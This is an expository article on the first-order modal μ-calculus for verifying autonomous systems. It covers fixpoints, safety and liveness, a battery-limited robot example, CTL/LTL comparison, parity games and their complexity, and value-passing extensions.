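# Verifying the safety of autonomous systems with the first-order modal μ-calculus

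## Transition systems, safety, liveness and fixpoints

The first-order modal μ-calculus is a logic for describing what a system may do, must do and can never do over time. "Modal" refers to operators that describe the system's possible next steps, "μ" (the Greek letter mu) refers to operators that define a condition in terms of itself, and "first-order" refers to variables that range over data such as numbers or messages. Computer scientists use such logics to prove that programs and machines meet their specifications. *First-order Mu-Calculus as a Framework for Program Verification* (Dam, 2004) describes one such effort, which began in 1995 at the Swedish research institute SICS and dealt mainly with programs in Erlang, a language that Ericsson developed for distributed applications. The same questions arise for a robot or any other autonomous system (one that acts for long stretches without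 a person approving each step), including whether it can ever reach a dangerous state and whether it will eventually finish its job.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Two kinds of tool answer such questions. One, the model checker, takes a description of the system and a specification written in logic, and searches the system's possible states to check whether the specification holds. If there are finitely many states, the search ends, and when the check fails, the tool often provides a run that shows the fault. But there can be too many states to search. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and a counter with no upper limit has infinitely many states.

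A theorem prover works on formulas instead of individual states. A person or a search procedure has to find a chain of deductions from the system's description to the specification, and the prover checks each step. A single deduction about an arbitrary n covers every value of n.

In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) explains that a model checker can test a claim on small instances of a program, while a proof for all instances requires a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It is less clear whether proof is easier, and Dam answers both yes and no. A well-chosen condition avoids the brute-force search, but a prover still has to cope with the explosion of combinations that parallel components cause. For programs that create new processes as they run, and for the mix of properties one wants to prove about them, Dam sees proof as the only option, because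 no algorithm decides all such questions.

### A robot as a transition system

Both methods work on a labelled transition system, which is a set of states with arrows between them, each labelled by the action that causes the change of state. An arrow labelled a is called an a-transition. The set of states may be infinite. A state may have several outgoing arrows, even several with the same label. This nondeterminism represents whatever the description of the system leaves open. Lamport lists user input, hardware failure and unpredictable timing among its sources.

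Take a robot that leaves a dock and comes back. Its state is a pair (d, b) of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), where d is the distance from the dock and b the battery level. It has three kinds of action:

| Action | Possible when | New state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| out | b ≥ d + 2 | (d + 1, b − 1) |
| home | d ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | (d − 1, b − 1) |
| charge(n), for any n ≥ 1 | d = 0 | (0, n) |

The robot starts at (0, 0), docked with an empty battery. It is stranded when d ≥ 1 and b = 0. The stranded states are the only states with no outgoing arrow.

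A run is a path along the arrows. One run goes from (0, 0) by charge(4) to (0, 4), out to (1, 3), out to (2, 2), then home to (1, 1) and home to (0, 0). At (2, 2) the robot cannot go further out, because that requires a battery level of at least 4. The battery has no maximum, so the system has infinitely many states, and a model checker that visits them one by one never finishes.

### Safety and liveness

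A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "the robot is never stranded". A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "whenever the robot is away, it eventually gets back to the dock". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a run that stops as one that repeats its last state for ever. Their definitions are:

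- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that lies in P.

A finite run can refute a safety claim but not a liveness claim. Once the robot reaches (1, 0), the claim "never stranded" is false, whatever happens next. But a robot that has wandered for a million steps might still return, so its run so far does not refute the claim "eventually returns".

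Many useful properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The program terminates with the right answer" combines a safety part (it never stops with a wrong answer) and a liveness part (it stops). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every sequence except those that lie in C but outside P. Then P is the intersection of C and L. If L were not a liveness property, some finite sequence would have all its continuations in C but outside P. Removing those continuations from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of C.

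The distinction matters because a safety proof uses a condition that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever. Away from the dock, the robot can only go out or home, and each move uses one unit of charge, so it can make at most b more moves before it returns or runs out of charge. If it is also never stranded, it returns. This argument assumes that the robot does not halt while a move is available. Lamport points out that a description that only lists permitted steps allows a system to stop at any point, so a designer has to add the assumption that it keeps going.

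A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, which may mean in a billion years. Lamport concedes that this makes proving liveness useless in theory, but defends it on practical grounds. A program that never finishes certainly does not finish soon enough, and a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, as when a robot avoids being stranded by staying in its dock.

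### Branching time, box and diamond

The definitions above take the linear-time view, which treats a system as a collection of separate runs. On the branching-time view, a state has a tree of possible futures, and "can happen" and "must happen" are different claims. Lamport's *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* (1980) illustrates the difference between the two views with two everyday sentences. "It doesn't always rain" is about one course of events and means that the rain eventually stops. "The program doesn't always produce the right answer" is about alternative courses of events and means, to most computer scientists, that the program might produce a wrong one.

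The paper argued for linear time, and Lamport still holds that knowing something might happen, without knowing its probability, is of almost no practical use in judging a system. But claims about possibility can expose a faulty description of the system, which matters directly for safety proofs. If a typo made the condition for "out" one that no state satisfies, the proof that the robot is never stranded would still succeed, and only the failure of "the robot can reach distance 1" would show that the description was wrong.

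The modal μ-calculus takes the branching view. Its two basic operators look one transition ahead:

- [a]φ, "box a", holds in a state if φ holds after every a-transition.
- ⟨a⟩φ, "diamond a", holds in a state if φ holds after at least one a-transition.

A dash stands for any action. In state (2, 1) the formula ⟨home⟩(b = 0) holds. So does [out](b = 100), because (2, 1) has no out-transition and a claim about every member of an empty collection is true. In a stranded state, every formula [−]φ holds for the same reason, and no formula ⟨−⟩φ holds. Box and diamond are dual, meaning that "not ⟨a⟩φ" is equivalent to "[a] not φ".

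Together, the box and diamond modalities can distinguish systems that have exactly the same runs. Suppose one machine offers both "left" and "right" after the action "start". A second machine has two start-transitions, one to a state that offers only "left" and one to a state that offers only "right". Both machines can produce start-left and start-right, but the formula [start]⟨left⟩true holds only for the first, because it requires "left" to be available after every start-transition.

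Safety and liveness can also be defined for trees, where the definitions can refer to all runs or to some run. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, call a property universally safe if it guarantees that nothing bad happens on any run, and existentially safe if it guarantees at least one run on which nothing bad happens. They proved that every branching-time property is the intersection of a universally safe property and a universally live one.

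### An invariant for the robot

The action "home" leads from state (2, 1), which is not stranded, to (1, 0), which is. We therefore cannot prove that the robot is never stranded by showing that every transition preserves the condition "not stranded". The robot never reaches (2, 1) from its start, but the condition does not exclude that state.

The stronger condition b ≥ d, enough charge to get home, does work. It is an invariant: it holds at the start and every transition preserves it. (Lamport calls this an inductive invariant, and uses the bare word for any condition true throughout every run.) The proof is a handful of small claims, which logicians write as sequents. A sequent Γ ⊢ Δ has a list of formulas on each side and means "if everything in Γ holds, something in Δ holds". Dam counts a sequent as valid if this is so in every model. For the robot:

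| What to check | Sequent |
| --- | --- |
| Start | ⊢ 0 ≥ 0 |
| out | b ≥ d, b ≥ d + 2 ⊢ b − 1 ≥ d + 1 |
| home | b ≥ d, d ≥ 1, b ≥ 1 ⊢ b − 1 ≥ d − 1 |
| charge(n) | b ≥ d, d = 0, n ≥ 1 ⊢ n ≥ 0 |
| Never stranded | b ≥ d ⊢ d = 0, b ≥ 1 |

These five lines of arithmetic are enough to check infinitely many states. The start needs no assumptions, so the left side of ⊢ is empty. The last sequent has two formulas on the right, which means that the robot is docked or has charge left.

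Claims typically need to be strengthened in this way. In one of Lamport's examples, each of N processes reads a shared number x, which starts at 0, and then sets x to one more than the value it read. When all have finished, x lies between 1 and N. This claim also holds in a state where one process has read the value N and all the others are done, because not all have finished, but the next step sets x to N + 1. No run reaches that state, but to exclude it the invariant has to bound x, and every value a process has read but not yet used, by the number of finished processes. Every condition that holds throughout all runs follows from some inductive invariant, but according to Lamport, writing one down is a skill that comes only with practice.

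### The Knaster–Tarski theorem

Invariants are one case of a more general idea. Let F be an operator that turns each set of states into another set of states. F is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output: S ⊆ T implies F(S) ⊆ F(T). Box, diamond, "and" and "or" all behave like this. A fixpoint of F is a set with F(S) = S. Knaster and Tarski showed in 1927 that a monotone operator on sets always has one. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, extended the result to complete lattices, which are ordered collections where every subcollection has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For sets of states, the theorem gives a greatest fixpoint νX.F(X) and a least fixpoint μX.F(X), with

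- νX.F(X) = the union of all sets S with S ⊆ F(S)
- μX.F(X) = the intersection of all sets S with F(S) ⊆ S

Let U be the union in the first line. Each set S in the union satisfies S ⊆ F(S) ⊆ F(U), because F is monotone, and so U ⊆ F(U). Applying F to both sides gives F(U) ⊆ F(F(U)), so F(U) is itself one of the sets in the union. Therefore F(U) ⊆ U, and hence F(U) = U. Every other fixpoint is also one of the sets in the union, so U is the greatest fixpoint. The same argument, with the inclusions reversed and an intersection in place of the union, gives the least fixpoint.

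Suppose a machine has three states and three transitions: idle to busy, busy to idle, and busy to broken. The diamond operator ⟨−⟩ maps a set of states S to F(S), the set of states with at least one transition into S.

| S | F(S) | S ⊆ F(S)? | F(S) ⊆ S? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ (the empty set) | ∅ | yes | yes |
| {idle} | {busy} | no | no |
| {busy} | {idle} | no | no |
| {broken} | {busy} | no | no |
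| {idle, busy} | {idle, busy} | yes | yes |
| {idle, broken} | {busy} | no | no |
| {busy, broken} | {idle, busy} | no | no |
| all three | {idle, busy} | no | yes |

The union of the sets with "yes" in the third column is {idle, busy}. This is the greatest fixpoint, the set of states from which the machine can run forever. The intersection of the sets with "yes" in the fourth column is ∅, the least fixpoint.

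Two proof principles follow at once from the formulas.

- If S ⊆ F(S), then S ⊆ νX.F(X), because S is one of the sets in the union.
- If F(S) ⊆ S, then μX.F(X) ⊆ S, because S is one of the sets in the intersection.

Either principle proves the robot safe. Let G(S) be the set of states that are not stranded and whose transitions all lead into S. Then νX.G(X) is the set of states from which the robot can never become stranded. Let I be the set of states with b ≥ d. The sequents above show that I ⊆ G(I), so I ⊆ νX.G(X). The start state is in I, so the robot can never become stranded from there. The inclusion fails at (2, 1) if I is replaced by the set of all states that are not stranded.

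We can also work forwards from the start state (0, 0). Let R(S) contain (0, 0) and every state reachable in one transition from a state in S. Then μX.R(X) is the set of reachable states. The sequents show that R(I) ⊆ I, so every reachable state has b ≥ d. This is proof by induction, expressed in terms of sets.

A liveness proof usually has to show that a given state belongs to a least fixpoint. Neither principle establishes this, so one has to look at how the fixpoint is built up in stages.

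### Approximants and ordinals

We can build a least fixpoint by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The sets produced along the way are called approximants. One round for each natural number is sometimes not enough, so the rounds are numbered with ordinals, which continue past the natural numbers with ω (omega), ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond. Apart from 0, each ordinal is either a successor, which comes directly after another ordinal, or a limit, like ω, which has no ordinal directly before it. Counting down from any ordinal ends after finitely many steps. From ω, for example, the first step down lands on some natural number n, and at most n steps remain.

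The stages of a least fixpoint are:

- μ^0 is the empty set.
- μ^(α+1) is F(μ^α).
- μ^λ, for a limit λ, is the union of all earlier stages.

For a greatest fixpoint, ν^0 is the set of all states, ν^(α+1) is F(ν^α), and each limit stage is the intersection of the earlier stages. Cousot and Cousot (1979) proved in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* that both constructions reach the fixpoint. The stages of a least fixpoint never shrink, and they can't grow forever because they would produce more distinct sets than there are sets of states. The growth therefore stops at some ordinal, and the stage reached there is the least fixpoint.

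For the robot's νX.G(X), stage 1 contains the states that are not stranded, stage 2 contains those that are also not one step from being stranded, and stage k contains exactly the states with b ≥ d or b ≥ k. Each stage is strictly smaller than the one before, since (k + 1, k) is in stage k but not in stage k + 1. The stages reach the fixpoint b ≥ d only at ω, so a program that computed them one after another would never finish, though checking that b ≥ d is an invariant takes five lines. The set b ≥ d is also the best possible answer, because from any state outside it the robot can only move toward the dock, and its battery runs out before it arrives.

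Some fixpoints need more than ω stages. *The mu-calculus and model-checking*, by Bradfield and Walukiewicz, discusses μX.[a]X, the set of states from which every sequence of a-transitions is finite. If each state has finitely many a-successors, the stages settle by ω. With infinite branching they may not, and the robot's charge(n) action branches infinitely. An example is μX.[−]X, the set of states from which every run stops, for a robot that has no "home" action and can charge only at (0, 0). From (0, 2k) this robot can go out exactly k times, so (0, 2k) enters at stage k + 1. The start (0, 0) has a transition to every one of these states, so it is not in any finite stage. Stage ω contains every state except (0, 0), and stage ω + 1 adds it. Every run from (0, 0) stops, but there is no upper bound on the lengths of these runs. The ordinals still give a proof that they stop, because each transition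 leads to a state that entered at a lower stage, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever.

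## Writing temporal properties in the modal μ-calculus

The propositional modal μ-calculus is a formal language for defining sets of states by fixpoints. "Propositional" means that its basic facts, such as "stranded", are names for sets of states. The language has no variables for numbers, so a formula can use the condition b ≥ d only if the description of the system includes a name for the set of states where it holds. Dana Scott and Jaco de Bakker introduced the μ-calculus in an unpublished 1969 manuscript. Dexter Kozen gave the modal version its usual form in 1982, along with axioms for deriving valid formulas.

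### Syntax and meaning

The table lists each kind of formula and the set of states where it holds. In the last two rows, φ(S) is the set of states where φ holds when the variable X stands for the set S.

| Formula | States where it holds |
| --- | --- |
| p | the states that carry the label p |
| ¬p | all other states |
| X | the set that X currently stands for |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | the intersection of the sets for φ and ψ |
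| φ ∨ ψ ("or") | the union of the sets for φ and ψ |
| [a]φ | states whose a-transitions all lead to states where φ holds |
| ⟨a⟩φ | states with an a-transition to a state where φ holds |
| νX.φ | the union of all sets S with S ⊆ φ(S) |
| μX.φ | the intersection of all sets S with φ(S) ⊆ S |

The two fixpoint rows are the Knaster–Tarski formulas, with φ as the operator F. The theorem needs F to be monotone, and negation breaks this, because a larger X gives a smaller ¬X. The formula μX.¬X would have to define a set equal to its own complement, and no such set exists. The usual rule therefore requires a fixpoint variable to occur positively, meaning under an even number of negations. The rule also excludes some harmless formulas, such as X ∨ ¬X, whose operator is monotone because the formula holds everywhere whatever X stands for. But a program can check the rule from the formula's syntax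 alone.

Bradfield and Walukiewicz get the same effect by allowing ¬ only in front of propositions, as in the table. This does not reduce expressive power, because a formula whose variables are all bound by μ or ν can be negated by swapping "and" with "or", box with diamond, μ with ν, and p with ¬p, while leaving the variables unchanged. For example, the negation of νX.(p ∧ [−]X) is μX.(¬p ∨ ⟨−⟩X).

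### Always, possibly, inevitably

**Always p** is written νX.(p ∧ [−]X). A state belongs to this fixpoint if p holds there and every transition leads to a state in the fixpoint. Unfolding it, by repeatedly replacing X with the whole formula, gives p ∧ [−](p ∧ [−](p ∧ …)). So p holds now, after any one transition, after any two, and so on. If p is "not stranded", this is the robot's safety property.

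With μ in place of ν, the formula becomes μX.(p ∧ [−]X), which holds only in states from which p always holds and every run stops. For the robot, with p as "not stranded", it holds in no state, because a run can stop only in a stranded state. As a rule of thumb, ν allows infinite unfolding, while μ allows only finitely many unfoldings along any path.

The formula μX.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩X) holds at the states from which p can be reached. Stage 1 of the fixpoint contains the states where p holds, and stage 2 adds those with a transition to such a state. A state whose shortest path to p has k transitions enters at stage k + 1. Every such path is finite, so the stages stop growing by stage ω, even when a state has infinitely many successors. If ν replaced μ, the formula would also hold at every state that starts an infinite path. A robot that keeps recharging at its dock forever would then satisfy the formula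 whether or not it could reach p.

The formula μX.(p ∨ (⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]X)) means that p is inevitable: either p holds now, or there is a next state and p is inevitable from every next state. The conjunct ⟨−⟩true means that some transition is possible. Without it, a stranded robot at (1, 0) would count as certain to return to the dock, because it has no transitions and so [−]X holds there for any X. State (2, 1) would then count too, because its only transition leads to (1, 0). Like every liveness claim about the robot, this one relies on the assumption that the system does not halt while a transition is available.

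### Sixteen states

If d, b and n can be at most 3, the robot has 16 states, and a program can evaluate each of these formulas. For the safety formula, νX.(¬stranded ∧ [−]X), the program starts with all 16 states and in each round removes the stranded states and those with a transition out of the current set.

| Stage | States removed | Reason | States left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | start with every state | 16 |
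| 1 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | stranded | 13 |
| 2 | (2, 1), (3, 1) | "home" leads to (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 11 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | "home" leads to (2, 1) | 10 |
| 4 | none | the set no longer changes | 10 |

The ten remaining states are (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3), exactly those with b ≥ d. So the program computes the invariant without anyone supplying it. The computation would never finish without the cap.

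"Return to the dock is inevitable" is a least fixpoint, so its computation starts from the empty set and adds states:

1. The four docked states enter first.
2. (1, 1) and (1, 2) follow, since their only transition leads to the dock.
3. (2, 2) and (2, 3) enter next, through "home".
4. (3, 3) enters through (2, 2). So does (1, 3), which had to wait because from there the robot may still go out to (2, 2).

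The result is the same ten states, since a robot away from the dock either returns or runs out of charge. Without ⟨−⟩true in the formula, the stages grow to 7, 11, 14 and then all 16 states, and the check gives the false result that even a stranded robot gets home.

The cap also changes what the robot can do. Computing where "distance 2 can be reached" holds first adds the four states with d = 2, then (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), and then stops. The start state (0, 0) is not included, because the robot needs a charge of 4 to get from there to distance 2. Without the cap, it can do so by charge(4), out, out, so the small instance gives the wrong answer for the unbounded system.

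### Fixpoints inside fixpoints

"p can always be reached again" needs two fixpoints:

νX.(μY.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩Y) ∧ [−]X)

The inner fixpoint means "p can be reached", and the outer one requires this to hold forever. The inner formula does not contain X, so a program can compute it once, treat the result as a new label, and then compute the outer fixpoint.

This shortcut fails for "some path meets p infinitely often":

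νX.μY.((p ∧ ⟨−⟩X) ∨ ⟨−⟩Y)

Here the path must reach, in finitely many steps, a state where p holds and from which it can continue into X. The inner fixpoint Y expresses the finite search for the next p. The outer fixpoint X restarts that search each time p is found, and may do so forever.

Take a machine with three states and four transitions: wait to wait, wait to work, work to off, and off to off. Let p be true only in "work". No path meets p more than once. The computation goes as follows:

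- At first X contains all three states. The inner computation begins with {work} and grows to {wait, work}, which becomes the new X.
- In the second round, p ∧ ⟨−⟩X requires a transition from "work" into {wait, work}. There is none, so the inner computation never gets started, and X becomes empty.

If we add a transition from "work" back to "wait", the second round gives {wait, work} again, so the computation stops. In general, the k-th value of X contains the states from which some path meets p at least k times and can then take another step. The inner fixpoint depends on X, so each outer round must recompute it.

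This mutual dependence between a least and a greatest fixpoint is called alternation. Bradfield and Walukiewicz define the alternation depth of a formula using chains of bound variables that switch between μ and ν, where each variable occurs free in the fixpoint formula of the next. "Always reachable again" has depth 1 despite its two fixpoints, while "infinitely often on some path" has depth 2.

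No formula of alternation depth 1 is equivalent to "infinitely often on some path". For example, νX.(μY.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩Y) ∧ ⟨−⟩X), which avoids the alternation, means only that p is reachable from every state along some path. This holds at "wait" in the original machine, because the machine can wait for ever while always being able to start work. Further levels of alternation add further expressive power.

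The order of the fixpoints also affects the meaning. With μ outside and ν inside, μX.(νY.(p ∧ ⟨−⟩Y) ∨ ⟨−⟩X) means that some path reaches a point after which p holds forever. This formula has depth 1 because the inner formula does not mention X.

### Comparison with CTL and LTL

Engineers more often write specifications in LTL or CTL, which are easier to read than the μ-calculus. LTL (linear temporal logic) describes a single path with operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("at some moment from now on"). A state satisfies an LTL formula if every path from it does. CTL (computation tree logic) puts a quantifier over paths directly in front of each such operator, either A ("on every path") or E ("on some path"). Both logics normally assume that every state has an outgoing transition, which can be ensured by adding a transition to itself for any state that lacks one.

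| Property | μ-calculus | CTL | LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always p | νX.(p ∧ [−]X) | AG p | G p |
| p can be reached | μX.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩X) | EF p | none |
| p is inevitable | μX.(p ∨ (⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]X)) | AF p | F p |
| p can always be reached again | νX.(μY.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩Y) ∧ [−]X) | AG EF p | none |
| Every path eventually has p for good | μX.νY.((p ∨ [−]X) ∧ [−]Y) | none | FG p |
| Some path meets p infinitely often | νX.μY.((p ∧ ⟨−⟩X) ∨ ⟨−⟩Y) | none | none |
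| p holds at every second state of every path | νX.(p ∧ [−][−]X) | none | none |

LTL cannot express "p can always be reached again", which can be shown with a machine that has only two states, "wait" and "work". Its transitions are wait to wait, wait to work and work to wait, and p is true only in "work". The property holds at "wait", but fails there if the transition from "wait" to "work" is deleted. Every run from "wait" that remains was already possible before the deletion, so any LTL formula that was true of all the earlier runs still holds.

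An LTL tool can still answer some questions about possibility indirectly. To find out whether p can be reached, one checks "always not p", and a counterexample shows that it can.

Each CTL operator translates into a single fixpoint that doesn't depend on any fixpoint outside it, so CTL can express only properties that have μ-calculus formulas of alternation depth 1. LTL formulas also translate into the μ-calculus, though the known translations can make them exponentially longer. The μ-calculus can express everything that CTL and LTL can, and more, but few people can read formulas like the sixth one in the table at sight.

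### Model checking as a game

A different way to understand such formulas is as a game between two players. Bradfield and Walukiewicz call them Eve, who tries to show that a formula holds in a state, and Adam, who tries to show that it does not. A position is a pair of a state and a formula, and the formula determines the move:

- At φ ∨ ψ Eve picks one of the two parts, and at φ ∧ ψ Adam does.
- At ⟨a⟩φ Eve picks an a-transition, and at [a]φ Adam does.
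- At a fixpoint formula nobody chooses, and play continues with its unfolding.
- At a proposition play ends. Eve wins if it is true in the current state, and Adam wins if it is false.

A player who has to move and cannot loses. This is how the game treats ⟨a⟩φ and [a]φ in a state with no a-transition.

Each position has a numerical rank, which is used to determine the winner of any play that never ends. Positions with a ν-formula have even ranks, those with a μ-formula have odd ranks, and a fixpoint never has a lower rank than one nested inside it. All other positions have rank 0. Eve wins an infinite play if the largest rank that occurs infinitely often is even. Games with this rule are called parity games. The formula holds in a state exactly when Eve has a winning strategy from the corresponding position.

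The game for the capped robot's safety formula has 64 positions, because each of the 16 states is paired with four formulas: the safety formula, its unfolding and the unfolding's two conjuncts. Adam makes all the choices. From (3, 2) he makes the "home" move to (2, 1), repeats it to reach (1, 0), and then picks "not stranded", which is false there, so he wins. From a state with b ≥ d he cannot force a win this way, so the play either ends with Eve winning or continues forever with rank 0.

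In the game for "some path meets p infinitely often", unfolding X has rank 2 and unfolding Y has rank 1. If Eve keeps the three-state machine waiting for ever, only Y unfolds, so the largest rank that recurs is 1 and she loses. The parity rule thus prevents her from putting off p for ever. If we add a transition from "work" back to "wait", she can keep going round that loop and unfold X each time, so rank 2 recurs and she wins.

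### How hard are parity games?

The number of positions is at most proportional to the number of states times the length of the formula. Any parity game can also be translated into a transition system and a formula. Model checking the μ-calculus on finite systems and finding the winner of a parity game are therefore equally hard, up to a linear factor.

In every parity game, one player has a winning strategy that fixes one move for each of that player's positions, regardless of earlier moves. Deciding which player wins is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems where short evidence can confirm a "yes" or a "no" answer respectively. The evidence is a list of the winner's moves, and one checks it by looking for a cycle that the other player could still use to win. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, and Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether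 a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

For a long time the best algorithms were far from polynomial time. Computing nested fixpoints round by round takes time exponential in the alternation depth. Calude, Jain, Khoussainov and colleagues (2017), in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that takes about n^(log m + 6) steps for n positions and m ranks. This bound is not polynomial, because m can grow with n, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced an algorithm that runs in time proportional to n²(n + e), where e is the number of possible moves. That claim has not settled the matter, since in October 2026 *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) still gave quasi-polynomial time as the known bound for parity games.

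A polynomial bound came a month later from a related problem, mean-payoff games. In these games, each move carries a numerical reward, and Max tries to make the long-run average reward high while Min tries to make it low. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games. Suppose a parity game has n positions, and each dead end has been replaced by a loop that its owner loses. Give every move out of a position of rank r the reward (−n)^r, and let Eve play as Max. Once both players fix their moves, play settles into a cycle of at most n positions. If the largest rank r on the cycle is even and above 0, positions of that rank contribute at least n^r, while the others take away at most (n − 1) · n^(r−1), so the total is positive. If every rank is 0, every reward is 1, and the total is again positive. If the largest rank is odd, the total is negative by the same argument. So Eve wins the parity game exactly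 when Max can secure a positive average.

The rewards in this reduction can be as large as n^r. Older algorithms for mean-payoff games helped little because their running time could grow with the size of the rewards. In October 2026, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) still described a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open question.

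Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) answered this question in November, in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. For a game of size N with k positions where chance picks the move, their algorithm takes N^O(2^k) arithmetic operations, however large the rewards are. When k = 0, this is polynomial in N, and the numbers stay short enough that the total running time is polynomial too. Lu and colleagues do not discuss parity games, but the reduction above carries their bound over, so parity games and finite-state model checking for the whole modal μ-calculus can be solved in polynomial time.

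Their algorithm first solves a discounted version of the game, in which later rewards count for less. It keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees against the best reply. Every round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees. The possible gaps fall into polynomially many narrow ranges of size, so the gap reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. With a suitable discount, the resulting strategies are also optimal for the long-run average. One step adapts a construction from OpenAI's November 2026 algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The number of operations that algorithm needs does not depend on the size of the numbers in the problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the question it settled one of the two big open problems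 in optimisation.

The new bound has so far changed little for verification in practice. The bound Lu and colleagues prove for a single subroutine grows with the sixtieth power of the number of positions. Most specifications have alternation depth 1 or 2, for which much simpler algorithms already ran in polynomial time. All these bounds also depend on the number of states, which still multiplies with every added component.

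## Adding data and first-order quantifiers

A formula of the propositional μ-calculus can name a single action such as charge(3), but it cannot refer to charge(n) for every n or compare the n in one action with a number that appears later. Some systems stop only because of the numbers they handle, and proofs about them require both capabilities. Gurov, Berezin and Kapron (1996) extended the logic to allow this in *A Modal μ-Calculus and a Proof System for Value Passing Processes*, which begins with a process that counts down.

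### A process that counts down

They describe the process in value-passing CCS, a small language based on Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems, in which processes send and receive values:

P = in(x).Q(x)

Q(x) = if x > 0 then out(x).Q(x − 1)

P receives an integer x and becomes Q(x). If x is positive, Q(x) outputs x and becomes Q(x − 1). Otherwise it stops. For example, after in(3), the process performs out(3), out(2) and out(1) and stops at Q(0). The states are P and Q(x) for every integer x, and P has a transition to each Q(x).

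Every run of P stops. If we erase the values to get a system small enough for a model checker, all the Q(x) merge into one state Q, which has an out-transition back to itself. The test x > 0, which ended the loop, disappears with the values, so the new process can output for ever. It can still do everything that P can, so we can use it to prove that P never does something bad, but its infinite run makes it useless for proving that P stops.

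In *Specification and Verification of Communicating Systems with Value Passing*, Gurov (1998) gives a more practical example, a cash machine that pays out any positive amount up to the current balance. It cannot make infinitely many withdrawals in a row, but a model that leaves out the amounts can. If the values come from a finite set, one can avoid this problem by treating each value as a separate label, though Gurov warns that the formulas may become huge and unreadable.

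The property of P that Gurov, Berezin and Kapron chose to formalise is

∀x.[in(x)]Π(x), where Π = μZ.λx.[out(x)]Z(x − 1)

The notation λx turns the formula after it into a predicate with argument x. So Π(3) unfolds to [out(3)]Π(2), then to [out(3)][out(2)]Π(1), and so on. Since μ allows only finitely many unfoldings along any path, Π(3) excludes the infinite sequence out(3), out(2), out(1), out(0), out(−1), …. The whole formula means that, whatever x the process receives, it cannot output x, x − 1, x − 2, … forever.

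This formula is weaker than termination. A process that receives x and then outputs 7 forever also satisfies the formula, because after out(7) only an out(6) could violate it, and the process never outputs 6. "Every run stops" is written μZ.[−]Z, which contains no data, but proving it for Q(x) requires data because the proof depends on how many outputs Q(x) has left.

The stages of μZ.[−]Z show this:

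| Stage | States that enter | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Q(x) for every x ≤ 0 | no transitions |
| 2 | Q(1) | its only transition leads to Q(0) |
| n + 1 | Q(n) | its only transition leads to Q(n − 1) |
| ω | none | the union of the finite stages |
| ω + 1 | P | all its transitions lead to states in stage ω |

P cannot enter at any finite stage k + 1, because it has a transition to Q(k), which is not yet in stage k. Like P, the robot without a "home" action has an action with infinitely many possible values, which is why it needed stage ω + 1.

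### Fixpoints that take arguments

The grammar separates formulas Φ, which hold or fail in a state, from predicates Π, which become formulas when they receive values:

Φ ::= b | Φ ∧ Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | [π]Φ | ⟨π⟩Φ | ∀x.Φ | ∃x.Φ | Π(e)

Π ::= Z | λx.Φ | μZ.Π | νZ.Π

Here b is a condition on data, such as x > 0, and e is an expression, such as x − 1. The symbol π stands for an input, an output or an internal step. Both x and e may be lists. Gurov and colleagues leave open which conditions and expressions to allow, and the power of the logic depends on that choice. The grammar has no negation, so every operator is monotone.

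Let D be the set of data values. A formula denotes a set of states, as before. A predicate with one argument denotes a function that maps each value in D to the set of states where the predicate holds of that value.

| Expression | What it denotes |
| --- | --- |
| b | all states if b is true, and no states if b is false |
| [a(e)]Φ | states whose a(v)-transitions all lead to states where Φ holds, where v is the value of e |
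| ⟨a(e)⟩Φ | states with an a(v)-transition to a state where Φ holds |
| ∀x.Φ | the intersection of the sets for Φ over all values of x |
| ∃x.Φ | the union of the sets for Φ over all values of x |
| λx.Φ | the function that takes each v to the set for Φ with x = v |
| Π(e) | the set that the function for Π gives for the value of e |
| μZ.Π, νZ.Π | the least and greatest fixpoints among such functions |

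For the last row we need an order on functions. Let f ⊑ g mean that f(v) ⊆ g(v) for every v. With this order the functions form a complete lattice, so Tarski's theorem applies. If F is the operator that Π defines, then μZ.Π takes v to the intersection of f(v) over all functions f with F(f) ⊑ f, and νZ.Π takes v to the union of f(v) over all functions f with f ⊑ F(f).

The stages of a fixpoint are now functions too. For the countdown's Π, stage 0 takes every value to the empty set. For k ≥ 1, stage k takes v to the set of all states if v < k, and to all states except Q(v) if v ≥ k. Stage ω takes every value to the set of all states, and the construction ends. It ends one stage earlier than the construction for μZ.[−]Z because the infinite choice of x is outside the fixpoint, in ∀x.[in(x)].

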